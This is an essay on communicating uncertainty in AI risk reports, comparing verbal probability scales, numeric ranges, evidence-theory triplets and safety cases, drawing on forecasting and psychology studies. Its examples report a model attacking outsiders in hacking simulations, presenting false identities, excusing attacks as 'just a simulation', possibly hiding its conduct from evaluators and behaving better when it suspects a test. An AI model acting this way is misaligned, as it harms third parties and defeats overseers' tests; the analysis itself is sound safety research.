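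Järviniemi and colleagues were less consistent in stating their confidence in their main explanation than in measuring it. They write in their executive summary that evidence "supports the hypothesis" of motivated reasoning, but conclude that Mythos 5 "likely engages" in it. These are different claims, because a result can support a hypothesis that remains improbable. In September, Anthropic instead used a colour scale from red (more concerning) to green (less concerning). It had only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state, and rated this finding orange. A reader can't tell whether orange means mildly worrying conduct or weak evidence of very worrying conduct.

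### How far the conduct generalises

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm, so its rate might be higher where attacks are easier. In Anthropic's replication of the related incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The original count was nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%.

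> In hacking exercises like these, without safeguards, Mythos 5 would act against outsiders in at least one run in ten. This is very likely (85–95%, illustrative). Confidence is moderate (illustrative).

The likelihood is high because all three rates exceed 10%. Evidence from two organisations and many scenarios supports this judgment, but most of the runs were simulations, and the real runs all came from a single challenge, where the lower limit of the rate is close to 10%.

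For ordinary use, Anthropic wrote in September that the behaviours in its own incidents were "unlikely to arise", because users don't normally instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The reasoning is sensible, but the sentence lacks a unit. On the US scale "unlikely" means 20–45%, which would be absurdly high for a single task and not very comforting for a whole year of use. A version that someone could check might read:

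> It is likely (55–80%, illustrative) that, in ordinary use with safeguards on, the model attacks an uninvolved party in fewer than 1 in 100,000 long tasks. Confidence in this judgment is low (illustrative).

The main support is a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which Anthropic found its four known incidents and nothing else as severe. However, Anthropic says the transcripts came largely from training and testing, not from customers' work, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. AISI's study can't fill the gap, since AISI says it has no evidence about settings other than hacking challenges. AISI does cite OpenAI's finding of signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic as a reason for caution. A model can evidently mistake real work for a simulation, and Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify its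 attack.

The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of AISI's simulated runs, but it acted harmfully in roughly 30% of Anthropic's replication. The two tests differed in design and in what they counted, so quoting either figure alone could mislead. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better. Anthropic credits improved training, and it reported in September that adding alignment exercises to training had reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. AISI's investigators point out that the newer Claude models suspect an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs.

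> Mythos 5.1 is likely (55–75%, illustrative) to be less inclined than Mythos 5 to attack outsiders when it does not suspect a test. Confidence is low (illustrative).

The training result makes the statement more probable than not. Confidence is low because evaluation awareness could account for most of the improvement. The two organisations might well agree on the likelihood and disagree only about the confidence, which they could find out by rating the two separately.

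### What the scales handle badly

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct towards the developer "a severe form of dishonesty". Whether it was also deception depends on the definition. Summerfield and colleagues require an attempt to mislead, and the use of false identities seems to qualify unless the model thought nobody was there. Bengio and colleagues require that the target hold a false belief, and it is unclear whether the developer was ever fooled. Many AI researchers care most about a third question, whether the model misled the people overseeing it.

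Calling Mythos 5 "likely (70%)" deceptive would mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about what "deceptive" means, and more transcripts could not resolve the uncertainty about meaning. An author has to divide the claim into parts before rating it. Mythos 5 presented false identities to the developer. This is an observation, so it needs no rating. Whether the developer believed them is unknown. The claim that Mythos 5 tried to hide its conduct from AISI can take a likelihood term, because the full transcripts could count for or against it.

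Claims about what a model believed cause similar problems. In July Anthropic wrote that, in the company's own tests, Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this statement and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. Adding a probability would not have fixed the original statement, because the model may not have had one settled belief. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. AISI found that the gap between answers and conduct shrank or disappeared in several other models when it asked them whether the developer was real instead of whether a real person would be harmed.

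The practical solution is to replace the claim about what the model believed with a prediction about what it would have done, such as whether it would have stopped if someone had told it that the developer was real. Experimenters can test this, and AISI did. But most people ask a broader question about the incident, which is whether the model knew what it was doing.

AISI's advice to other evaluators is also hard to classify. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has stated that it is in a simulation. Part of this advice rests on the finding that such statements are weak evidence of a real simulation, which could be reported with a likelihood term. The rest is a recommendation about which error evaluators should try harder to avoid, and it belongs in the section on what to do.

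## The case for numbers, and how readers take the words

Some researchers think defining the words is not enough and authors should give a percentage or a range instead. A report's writers have to follow its glossary, but readers who never open it will keep interpreting "unlikely" in their usual way. Even Egg Syntax, an advocate of defined words, usually preferred a number.

Much of this dispute is empirical, and psychologists have studied it for decades. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, most studies find that a person understands "likely" in much the same way each time. But one person may take it to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%.

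### What people hear in the climate panel's terms

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Some readers saw only the words, others could consult the IPCC's table of official meanings as often as they liked, and a third group saw the numbers next to the word in the sentence. Readers' estimates differed from the official meanings even when they had the table, but were closer when the numbers were in the sentence.

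*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger version, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Each person read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. One group could consult the table, while the other saw the range in the text, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) reports that members of the public put "very likely" at 62% on average, compared with the panel's intended range of more than 90%.

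With the numbers in the text, the share of answers that matched the panel's definitions rose from 27% to 40%. That is an improvement, but 40% is still low given that readers had the definitions in front of them. David Budescu, who led the study, told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that people's own views of the event may have influenced their answers. Someone who doubts that heatwaves will become more frequent may give a low figure whatever the sentence says. Adding numbers doesn't prevent this, and readers with firm opinions about AI would probably do the same.

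Another possible remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu's team asked people what the four terms meant to them in daily life, and used the American answers to draw new boundaries between the terms. About 40% of the Australian and British answers matched these boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's own. So better definitions can help about as much as printed numbers. Budescu recommends both separate bands that follow ordinary usage and a range beside every term, which authors may narrow when they know more, as in "likely (65%–75%)". For AI developers, new boundaries would have the drawback of adding one more scale on which "likely" means something different.

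### Numbers beside the words, or in their place

The climate panel's ranges overlap, which may have made the task harder. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the test with the US intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 people to one of four formats and showed them sentences from published intelligence reports. They mainly measured how much a reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale defines it as 5–20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, so the overlap is about 53%.

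| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Word with a range that appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link did little good because only 47% of the people who had it ever opened the table. Among those who did, the overlap was still just 44%, perhaps because they checked the table for only about two of the eight sentences. In Budescu's international survey, readers clicked on their table about one time in eight. A developer that defines "very low" in an appendix should expect similarly few readers to look up the definition.

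The participants in this experiment had signed up to hear about a research project, and more than half were Australian. People who were better with numbers interpreted the terms more in line with the scale, although the correlation was modest (0.25). A less motivated public might do worse than these figures suggest, and a regulator's staff might do better. The ranking of the formats is more reliable than the percentages, because the bracketed range performed best for all four terms.

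Authors who give a numeric range might not need the word at all. Psychologists tested this with about 1,200 people in the United States and Canada, using NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Participants saw the scale and then read an invented forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians, which gave the probability as a word, a range or both. Among those who had seen the scale with its numbers, about 40% of people given only a word made a best estimate inside the official range, compared with about 69% in each of the other two groups.

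People who saw only the word estimated the probability poorly. Their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, though they had read the scale moments before. Nearly a quarter answered exactly 50%, which may have meant "don't know". The test covered one scenario and one pair of terms, so the results may not apply to every document. But adding the word to the range made no measurable difference to how well people understood the probability, so the case for including words has to rest on some other benefit.

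Authors who want to use both a word and a number should probably put the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people associated "unlikely" with things that never happen, such as an exam grade that no student has received. A follow-up study compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people leaned towards outcomes at the far end of the range or beyond it, even though the number followed. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one. This evidence suggests that "10–20% (unlikely)" is a safer way to report the chance of a hidden aim than "unlikely (10–20%)".

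People also seem to pass on numbers more accurately than words. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied the retelling of messages from official documents on politics, the environment, health and the economy, and concluded that numbers were more likely than words to be passed on accurately and without bias. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the larger experiments, but it is consistent with how headlines weakened or dropped the probability term in the British forecast about AI-powered malware. A journalist can still leave out "80–90%", but is less likely to change it to a different figure without noticing.

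### What a word conveys besides a probability

People also interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. *Communicating environmental risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) examined the severity effect, in which readers infer a higher probability from the same word when the outcome is grave than when it is neutral. Suppose a developer writes that a model is "unlikely" to misreport a test result and "unlikely" to help cause a catastrophe. Even if the developer means 20–45% both times, many readers will think the catastrophe is more probable.

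Another effect works in the opposite direction. People read a word as meaning a lower probability when the event is rare in general, and a catastrophe caused by AI has never happened. A table of definitions can't show which effect will be stronger for a given reader. Training doesn't reliably remove such effects. Weather forecasters learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, but Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which the forecasters' interpretations varied with context as much as other people's. This is a strong reason to print the number for catastrophic risks, where a misreading does the most harm and the reader has no experience to correct it.

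The climate panel describes improbable outcomes in negative terms, as "unlikely" rather than as having "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people and found that participants perceived less scientific consensus behind outcomes described negatively. If the same holds for AI, a reader may take "the model is unlikely to be scheming" as a sign that experts disagree, even when several teams have reached the same result. The likelihood term would then interfere with the confidence rating, which is meant to show how much experts agree.

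Probability words can also imply advice. In the second of two experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the reverse. "There is a small chance that it will fail" sounds like a warning, and "it is unlikely to fail" sounds like permission, though both could describe a 10% chance. In a related role-playing experiment, people who read positive wording, such as "there is a small chance", more often took the precautions they needed. An author who moves every recommendation into its own section to keep evidence apart from advice can therefore still recommend something through the choice between "a small chance" and "unlikely".

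An author may even choose words for this reason. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) asked people to report probabilities to strangers online, and asked academic researchers to report the sizes of economic effects to government policymakers. Senders used language strategically when they wanted to persuade. Someone who knows that the chance is 57% and wants it to seem higher would have to lie to write "66%", but can truthfully write "probable". AI developers assess their own products and have an interest in the result. The experiments don't show that any developer chooses words strategically, but they show why an outsider might want a number from a company that writes "very low".

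### What precision is worth

The second argument for numbers is that putting a probability into words loses information the author has. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 percentage forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded the forecasts to the few values that common verbal scales allow, including the scale for US intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

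The accuracy lost by replacing a number with a word depends on the width of the band the word covers. A rough estimate assumes that a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated and spread evenly over the band, and that the reader, who sees only the word, takes the middle of the band. The usual penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

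| Term | Band | Increase in the average penalty from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (US) | 1–5% | About 0.5% |
| Very unlikely (US) | 5–20% | About 1.7% |
| Unlikely (US) | 20–45% | About 2.4% |
| Unlikely (IPCC) | 0–33% | About 7% |

These losses are small, and misreadings cause much larger ones. If the true chance is 95% and the reader takes it to be 62%, the public's average reading of "very likely", the average penalty more than triples, from about 0.05 to about 0.16. Readers' misunderstanding of words is therefore a much stronger reason to use numbers than the precision lost in rounding.

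The one exception concerns the risks that matter most. Errors among very small probabilities barely change the squared penalty. Reading a 1 in 10,000 chance as 3% adds less than 0.001 to the penalty but overstates the danger by a factor of 300. That error could determine how much someone spends on preventing a catastrophe.

Precise probabilities are also useful only if the author can reliably tell them apart. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of political events can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than the seven on the US scale. Those forecasters worked on questions that were soon settled, so their answers could be checked. Nobody has shown the same skill in judging whether a model has hidden aims, and a developer's choice of 12% over 15% there may reflect little more than mood.

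### Multiplying two words

Numbers also let readers calculate. Suppose a harm is "very unlikely" to arise, and safeguards are "likely" to stop it if it does. Anthropic's August 2026 argument contains steps of this kind. If both estimates were given as numbers, a reader could calculate the chance that the harm arises and gets past the safeguards.

| Step | US scale | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|
| The harm arises ("very unlikely") | 5–20% | 0–10% |
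| Safeguards stop it ("likely") | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Safeguards fail | 20–45% | 0–34% |
| The harm arises and safeguards fail | 1–9% | 0–3.4% |

The last row multiplies the first by the third. On the US scale, this gives a range from 1% (5% times 20%) to 9% (20% times 45%). On the IPCC scale, it gives only an upper limit, 3.4%. The same two terms therefore allow a higher risk on the US scale. No single US term matches the 1% to 9% range, which covers most of "almost no chance" and the lower part of "very unlikely".

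The relative spread grows with each step. If a second safeguard is also "likely" to work when the first fails, the US range becomes roughly 0.2% to 4%, so the top is 20 times the bottom. In the case with one safeguard, an author who had 10% and 70% in mind could have written that the chance of unmitigated harm was 3%, and the reader would not have had to work out a range.

The calculation is valid only if the second probability is conditional on the first, so it must describe how well the safeguards work *in the cases where the harm has arisen*. Their general success rate may be quite different. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's monitoring stops 80% of all misbehaviour, most of it clumsy, but only 40% of misbehaviour by a model that has already hidden its aims through every test. If the chance of such a model is 10%, the general rate gives a 2% chance of unmitigated harm and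 the conditional rate gives 6%. Mowshowitz's doubt about safeguards against misalignment that a company has long failed to notice concerns this conditional rate. A sentence such as "our safeguards are likely to be effective" omits the condition, and replacing "likely" with a percentage would not supply it.

Anthropic's phrase for those safeguards was "somewhat likely", which has no range on either scale, so readers have to assume one before they can do the calculation. The US scale has no gap where the phrase could fit, because "likely" starts at 55%, where "roughly even chance" ends. The climate panel would call anything above 50% "more likely than not", which may be what Anthropic meant. If Anthropic meant 50–70%, the failure rate would be 30–50%, and the US calculation would give 1.5% to 10%.

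### Do numbers claim too much?

The usual objection to using numbers, which Britain's intelligence assessors share, is that a percentage looks like a measurement even when it is a judgment. A related worry is that the number will end up in headlines, as the 96% blackmail rate in *Agentic Misalignment* did.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of what words and numeric ranges convey, notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident when compared with what actually happened, and that they sometimes break the rules of probability. But an author who is overconfident at 95% will be equally overconfident with "almost certain", and the overconfidence will be harder to see. An author who fears that 12% looks too exact can write 5–20%, which is no more precise than "very unlikely" on the US scale.

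Wintle and colleagues describe an encouraging trial in a Canadian intelligence unit. From 2004 to 2011, analysts there added a figure out of ten to their terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts objected at first, especially to percentages, because readers might think that someone had calculated them scientifically. They got used to it, and the manager who ran the trial reported that people paid closer attention to the judgments. He was also promoting the change, so his account is not neutral.

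*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested whether communicating uncertainty damages trust. The 5,780 participants were told about the uncertainty around facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, sometimes in words and sometimes as a numeric range. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

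The experiments address the fear that an honest range will make a developer look incompetent, but that is only part of the objection to numbers. They used uncertain facts, such as the number of people who had migrated, where a range has a statistical basis. A 5–20% chance that a model has hidden aims is somebody's judgment, and readers might trust it too much rather than too little.

Earlier work had suggested that numbers protect a forecaster's reputation. Collins and Mandel found this only when the forecaster had called an event improbable and it then happened. When the improbable event did not happen, words did better, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. A company that expects its "very unlikely" catastrophe not to happen may therefore have a slight reputational reason to prefer words, but that would be a bad reason to choose a format for reporting danger.

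These experiments don't remove the worry about headlines. The best defence is to state a figure and the conditions behind it in the same sentence, so that a journalist can only cut the conditions deliberately.

### How language models use the words

Some people now use language models to help them write and read safety reports, and Anthropic had one review the draft of its August risk report. If models attach different probabilities to these words than people do, they could change a report's meaning without changing its facts.

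Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with the averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people for the rest. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Neither group seems to take the word as Kent did, to mean that nobody can give odds.

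The practical danger is that readers will be falsely reassured, because a model that calls a fault "unlikely" may use the word for a higher probability than they take it to mean. This gap may be wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the measured difference was only about two percentage points and statistically marginal.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and later asked the model to turn its own word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was 4.5 points from the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Four smaller models did worse than if they had always answered 50. Stronger models have appeared since and may well do even better, but a company that uses a small, cheap model to summarise documents can't count on similar accuracy.

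Being consistent on a list of isolated words is also easier than being consistent in use. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses a word such as "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent sense. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, and estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. The confidence behind each phrase was fairly stable within one kind of task but shifted across tasks. For GPT-5, the typical error in predicting confidence from the phrase rose from 11 points to 26. A reader who had learned what "likely" meant in a model's answers to medical questions could not safely assume it meant the same in mathematics, let alone in a judgment about another model's aims.

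Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested two ways of converting models' hedges into numbers. They first collected human ratings of 115 expressions and used those as the values. In seven of eight tests, these values helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems they did worse than chance. The researchers then fitted a separate table to each model, giving each phrase the value that best matched how often the model's answers containing that phrase were right. This worked considerably better, but it needs many questions with known answers, which research on hidden aims lacks.

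Models can also let their own beliefs affect how they interpret other people's words. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, by Belém, Kelly and colleagues, examined whether a model can report how sure a speaker is without mixing in its own opinion. As Petridis and colleagues summarise the result, models gave the same expression a higher probability when they believed the statement than when they didn't, and this bias was much larger than in people. A model that summarises "it is unlikely that the system has hidden aims" might therefore shift the probability towards its own view, which is a particular concern when the system is a version of itself.

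Models also do poorly when they assign confidence ratings from memory. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the confidence labels from statements in IPCC reports and asked models to restore them. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people with degrees in other subjects. Almost all the models were overconfident, especially on statements that the IPCC had rated low or medium, and longer reasoning didn't help. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3%, probably because it could find the IPCC's text. A model summarising a risk report already has the text and doesn't need to guess the ratings, but it may still drop or reword one. A person checking the summary will spot a changed number more easily than a changed word.

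## The case against a single probability

To use either defined words or percentages, an author needs a probability to report. Some researchers doubt that anyone has one for a claim such as "this model is scheming". They distinguish uncertainty that comes from a process that varies, like the roll of a die, from uncertainty that comes from not knowing the facts. Risk analysts call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. Uncertainty about whether a particular model has a hidden aim is almost entirely epistemic, because the model either has one or doesn't.

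*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues against using a single probability for AI catastrophes in general. Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an apocalypse. In one study Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn suspects that some of this gap comes from people using one number to answer different questions.

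Lohn doesn't object to probabilities where statistics support them, as they do for computer intrusions. There are also some figures on deception, including one experiment's finding that models kept up a deception 85% of the time. But that is the rate within the experiment, and experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people in real use.

### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn's main illustration is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces: one has a star and two are blank. You know nothing about the other three. There are at least three sensible answers to the question of whether a star will come up:

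| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How certain can you be of a star? | 1/6 (17%) | Only one face definitely has a star |
| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 (67%) | Every face except the two blank ones could have a star |
| How likely is a star? | 1/3 (33%) | One in three of the faces you have seen has a star, and the rest may be similar |

In evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, the first answer is the *Belief* in a star and the second is its *Plausibility*. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Belief in a blank is 2/6. They don't add up to 1 because you haven't seen half of the die. That unseen half is also the gap between the Belief and the Plausibility of a star. If you saw all six faces, both numbers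 would equal the probability.

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the general definitions of Belief and Plausibility. An analyst distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possible answers, including sets with several members, such as "star or blank". Belief in a proposition is the sum of the masses on sets wholly inside it, and Plausibility is the sum of the masses on sets overlapping it. The Plausibility of a proposition is therefore 1 minus the Belief in its opposite.

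The theory suits evidence from a source of doubtful reliability. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation justifies 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, since an unreliable accusation doesn't show that someone is innocent. Similarly, if there is a 30% chance that a scheming test can be trusted, a clean result gives 30% Belief that the model isn't scheming, and the other 70% supports neither conclusion.

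### Two ways to reach 25%

Lohn writes each judgment as a triplet, [C, N, I], for certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die. Two very different triplets can then produce the same probability:

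| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 |

An expert with either triplet would write "25%", or "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is mostly implausible. The second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing. More research couldn't change the first expert's answer but could completely change the second's.

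The same arithmetic could account for the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. The two groups could therefore have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown, though Lohn doesn't claim that they do. Related research found that they relied on different arguments. The concerned group pointed to more intelligent species that had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly. The only way to find out whether the groups have the same Belief is to ask them. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

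### A triplet for one claim about scheming

Lohn's brief has no triplet for scheming, so the figures here are illustrative. The proposition is that a model at work inside the company that built it is hiding a lasting aim which its overseers did not intend. The auditors have two pieces of evidence:

- They searched for a hidden aim and found none. The model often recognised the tests, so they give only a 30% chance that the search settles the question: [0, 0.3, 0.7].
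- In a few transcripts the model concealed what it had done. They give a 5% chance that these transcripts reveal a hidden aim, since a trained habit or role-play could also explain them: [0.05, 0, 0.95].

If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the auditors can multiply their probabilities. The probability that only the transcripts are reliable, which supports scheming, is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The probability that only the search is reliable, which counts against scheming, is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The probability that neither is reliable is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The remaining 0.015 falls on both being reliable, which is impossible because they contradict each other. A cautious analyst adds this 0.015 to the 0.665 and treats the sum as ignorance, giving [0.035, 0.285, 0.68].

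The Belief that the model is scheming is about 4%, the Plausibility is about 72%, and Lohn's formula gives a probability of about 11%. The auditors could correctly report "very unlikely (11%)" on the US scale, but readers would not learn that about two thirds of the probability mass is assigned to neither answer. Suppose the auditors then run a second, independent search that the model can't recognise and that they trust at 60%. If this search also finds nothing, the triplet becomes roughly [0.01, 0.68, 0.30], and the Plausibility falls from 72% to 32%.

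High ignorance resembles the climate panel's "low confidence", but the panel attaches its confidence to a finding. A triplet can be given without a finding, and it records separately how far the evidence points each way. However, a triplet can hide disagreement that the panel's scale would show. A fair coin is [0.5, 0.5, 0], and so is the average of two experts who are each completely certain of opposite answers. The panel could report high confidence about the coin but would have to report low agreement between the experts.

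Unlike the panel's scale, a triplet also requires numbers no matter how little anyone knows. Lohn admits that these numbers too are "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler option: give a range of probabilities and separately rate the "strength of knowledge" behind it. An evaluator would write that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of a 40% chance. For the scheming example, the obvious range is from the Belief to the Plausibility, or about 4% to 72%. Sentz and Ferson treat these as lower and upper bounds on a probability, but Lohn warns that this reading can fail when an analyst has combined conflicting sources.

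### An argument that readers can attack

An author can also publish the whole argument, so readers don't have to rely on a summary number. Engineers call such a document a safety case. It supports one main claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk", with smaller claims and the evidence for each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, applies the method to the risk of people using AI for cyberattacks.

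One of their hypothetical claims is that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. They divide it into three claims: the company detects the attack within one day, revises its safety case within five days, and switches the model off within one more. They connect these claims with the explicit assumption that each step begins as soon as the previous one ends. A successful drill supports the claim about switching off, but a critic could argue that executives under commercial pressure would not follow the procedure they had rehearsed.

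Barrett and colleagues call such an objection a defeater, and they distinguish three types. The examples here apply them to the claim that an audit would have found any hidden aim:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, another team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and the audit misses it.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the auditors saw only some of the transcripts.
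- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. If the model recognised the tests, it would have produced a clean result whether or not it was scheming.

A triplet would combine all three in the ignorance figure, whereas the argued version shows which one applies and so what the developer would have to do about it.

Samuel Bowman, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, described in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* how hard it is to write a safety case. The more modest name "risk report" reflects this difficulty, since safety cases in many other industries rely on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety research does not yet have.

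The team had first planned three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it would not want to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but the team could not rule out rare situations that would make a model act out of character. And no leading developer had all the monitoring needed to make the third argument compelling.

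The team instead listed nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or a model stealing its own weights. It defended a few dozen small claims, then explained in a couple of pages per route how those claims together showed that the risk was low. The work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, often about who would notice a particular kind of misbehaviour and how quickly they would respond. A separate team at Anthropic and the evaluator METR each checked the result. Both disagreed with parts of the argument but accepted its conclusion, which they could not have done if the team had reported only that the risk was "very low".

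### Language models as a panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues also tried to put probabilities on the claims and defeaters in a safety case. They had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as economist and futurist. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The process ended when the estimates were close enough together, or after five rounds.

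They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the site's users. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to the cyberattack safety case, and it gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19%, plus or minus 5%, to the eighth, which was that models scheme and get around fine-tuning (further training that testers use to bring out hidden abilities).

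That margin is the variation between ten repeats of the whole exercise, so it shows that the panel gives consistent answers, not that 19% is close to the truth. In Lohn's terms, it measures chance but not ignorance. Fifty copies of one model also share its blind spots, even if they are given different job titles. The panel's good record on Metaculus is some evidence that the method works, but that record comes from questions with known answers, and few questions about scheming have one.

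### Do decisions need a probability anyway?

Defenders of a single probability reply that a company must eventually release a model or hold it back. If releasing a scheming model would do five times as much harm as a delay, release makes sense only when the probability of scheming is below 20%. A company that releases the model acts as though the probability were that low, even if it doesn't report one.

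Philippe Smets, an evidence theorist, largely accepted this. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains his proposal that people hold their beliefs in the form evidence theory gives them, and convert them into ordinary probabilities when they have to decide. But the decision can depend on how they convert them. Smets's formula, which *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) sets out, divides the ignorance equally among the possibilities. For the invented scheming triplet, that gives 0.035 + 0.34, or about 38%, where Lohn's formula gave 11%. The company would release the model under Lohn's formula and hold it back under Smets's.

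Both formulas are hard to defend. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) objects that people adopted evidence theory largely to avoid arbitrary assumptions such as an equal split. Lohn's formula gives strange results when there is no evidence against a claim. For example, a triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] gives a probability of 100%, even though the analyst has only one very weak hint.

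The defenders are right that a decision implies a probability, or at least an upper or lower limit on one, but that probability may not summarize the evidence well. Readers can tell from the triplet that the decision depends on how the company handles its ignorance. If they saw only "11%", they would think the evidence had settled it.

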